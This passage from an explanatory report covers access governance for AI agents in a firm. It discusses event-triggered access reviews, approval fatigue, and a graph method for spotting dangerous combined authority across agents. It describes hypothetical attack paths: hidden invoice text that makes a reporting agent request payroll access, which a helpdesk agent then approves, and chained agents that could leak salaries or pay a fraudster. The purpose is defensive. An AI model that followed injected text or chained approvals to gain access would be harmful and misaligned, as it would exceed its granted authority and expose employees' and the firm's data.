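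Suspending the agent is safer than deleting it, since the department heads may need their figures. Whoever takes it over should justify its access afresh. If Ruth's successor accepts the agent as it is, Ruth's leftover access will be passed on again, and the successor may be able to use the agent to open things they couldn't open themselves.

Agents aren't on the payroll, but a firm could charge each agent's running costs to its owner's department and suspend any agent whose costs no current employee will accept. This would give managers their own reason to ask about an agent they don't recognise, much as payroll does with employees. It wouldn't work for very cheap agents, because nobody would bother to question their costs.

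A change of purpose is harder to detect, because an agent can start doing different work without any administrative event. Surapani and colleagues advise requiring fresh approval for new tools, but this catches only some of these changes. If a team stops using an agent for payments but keeps it for reports, the team adds no tool and needs no new approval, so the agent keeps its payment rights. Comparing the agent's recent tasks with its written purpose, perhaps once a month, would catch more of these changes.

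The main argument against event-triggered checks is that people asked to approve more often are more likely to approve without thinking. Anthropic's testers became less likely to reject a dangerous command as they saw more prompts. NIST compares the danger to attacks in which criminals send login notifications until the victim approves one to make them stop. A new manager who receives a list of Ruth's agents during a busy handover may well decide to keep them all for now.

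This is a good argument against adding event-triggered checks to the existing reviews, but a weaker one against replacing the campaigns with them. At the firm with 500 agents and 40 entitlements each, reviewing everything quarterly requires 80,000 decisions a year. If 15% of owners move or leave in a year, and a fifth of the agents change purpose, checking those 175 agents requires 7,000 decisions. Judging a random sample of 385 entitlements twice brings the total to 7,770, less than a tenth of the quarterly reviews' total. A yearly campaign, where regulators require one, would add another 20,000.

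Checks after a job change may also be more accurate than routine reviews, because more of the listed access is wrong. A reviewer who approves everything in a routine review will usually be right, but most access that someone held only for a former job should be removed. This may partly explain why the students in Baumer and colleagues' experiment did so well. The firm can test whether these checks are more accurate by planting wrong entries in both types. If reviewers catch fewer of the planted entries as they are given more checks, the firm is asking them to check too often.

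No person could keep up with reviewing the access of an agent that changes tasks many times a day, so people should review only the limits on what access software can grant the agent.

### Authority that no single entitlement reveals

An audit can miss dangerous access even if it judges every entitlement correctly. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives two reasons: an agent may be able to approve access it doesn't have, and rights held by different agents can combine.

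Suppose the firm's helpdesk agent approves routine access requests. Neither it nor Ruth's new reporting agent can open payroll files, but the reporting agent can submit a request with a reason. If hidden text in an invoice causes the reporting agent to request payroll access "to reconcile staff costs", the helpdesk agent might approve it. A reviewer who read both lists of entitlements would find no payroll access on either, because the access would come through the helpdesk agent's right to approve requests, which looks like routine administration.

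For the second problem, suppose a payroll agent calculates staff costs and saves a summary in the planning folder. Another agent reads delivery dates from the same folder and posts updates on a website for suppliers. Both agents need all their entitlements, so a review would remove nothing. But if the payroll agent includes individual salaries in its summary by mistake, the other agent could publish them. Surapani and colleagues list limiting combined authority among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

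Reviewers can't find such combinations by reading lists, because there are too many. Ruth's 200 entitlements alone form 19,900 pairs. Parisel proposes that software search for them before an agent does any harm:

1. The firm places its resources on a tree, with the whole organisation at the top and divisions, departments and teams below.
2. The software draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read. If two agents can message each other directly, it links them in both directions, because a reply can also carry a harmful instruction.
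3. It keeps only links that span a large enough distance on the tree.
4. It follows the links and adds up everything that each agent and the agents it can influence are able to do.
5. It flags any chain in which one agent can approve another's access, or which connects areas that the firm wants to keep separate.

The distance between two different resources is:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is how many levels below the top the two resources' branches meet, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In Parisel's example, F is 1.75 for most of the important resources. Two of these in the same finance team are 0.014 apart, because their branches meet three levels down. One in finance and one in engineering are 0.22 apart, and two whose branches meet only at the top are 0.875 apart. Parisel keeps links of about 0.22 or more.

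The example has ten invented agents. In one pair, one agent requests information and also supplies the evidence the other uses to decide whether to release it, much as Ruth's agent supplies its own reason to the helpdesk. Each agent is within the limit Parisel sets for a single agent's reach, and the method flags them only because it checks them together.

However, the same definitions would miss the salary leak. For agents that share a folder, Parisel measures the distance between what the first can *write* and what the second can *read*. The payroll agent writes only to the planning folder and the other agent reads only from it, so the distance is zero and the software drops the link. The measure leaves out what the first agent reads and what the second writes, which is where the danger comes from. If the two agents could message each other directly, the method would count everything each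 can do and would probably flag them.

The distance threshold can also hide risks within a department. If two agents work only in finance, and one creates suppliers while the other approves payments, together they could pay a fraudster. In Parisel's example, no two finance resources are more than 0.0625 apart, even with the highest sensitivity factor, so the software would ignore the link between these agents. Lowering the threshold would reveal it, along with many harmless links that someone would have to check.

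Parisel acknowledges that the method also treats reading a file and deleting it as equally far-reaching, ignores the order of events, and depends on the firm correctly recording who can approve what. Nobody has yet measured how many of its warnings would be useful in a real organisation. Until someone does, a firm could begin with two shorter lists, one of every agent that can approve access or change permissions, such as the helpdesk agent, and one of every place where one agent writes and another reads, such as the planning folder.
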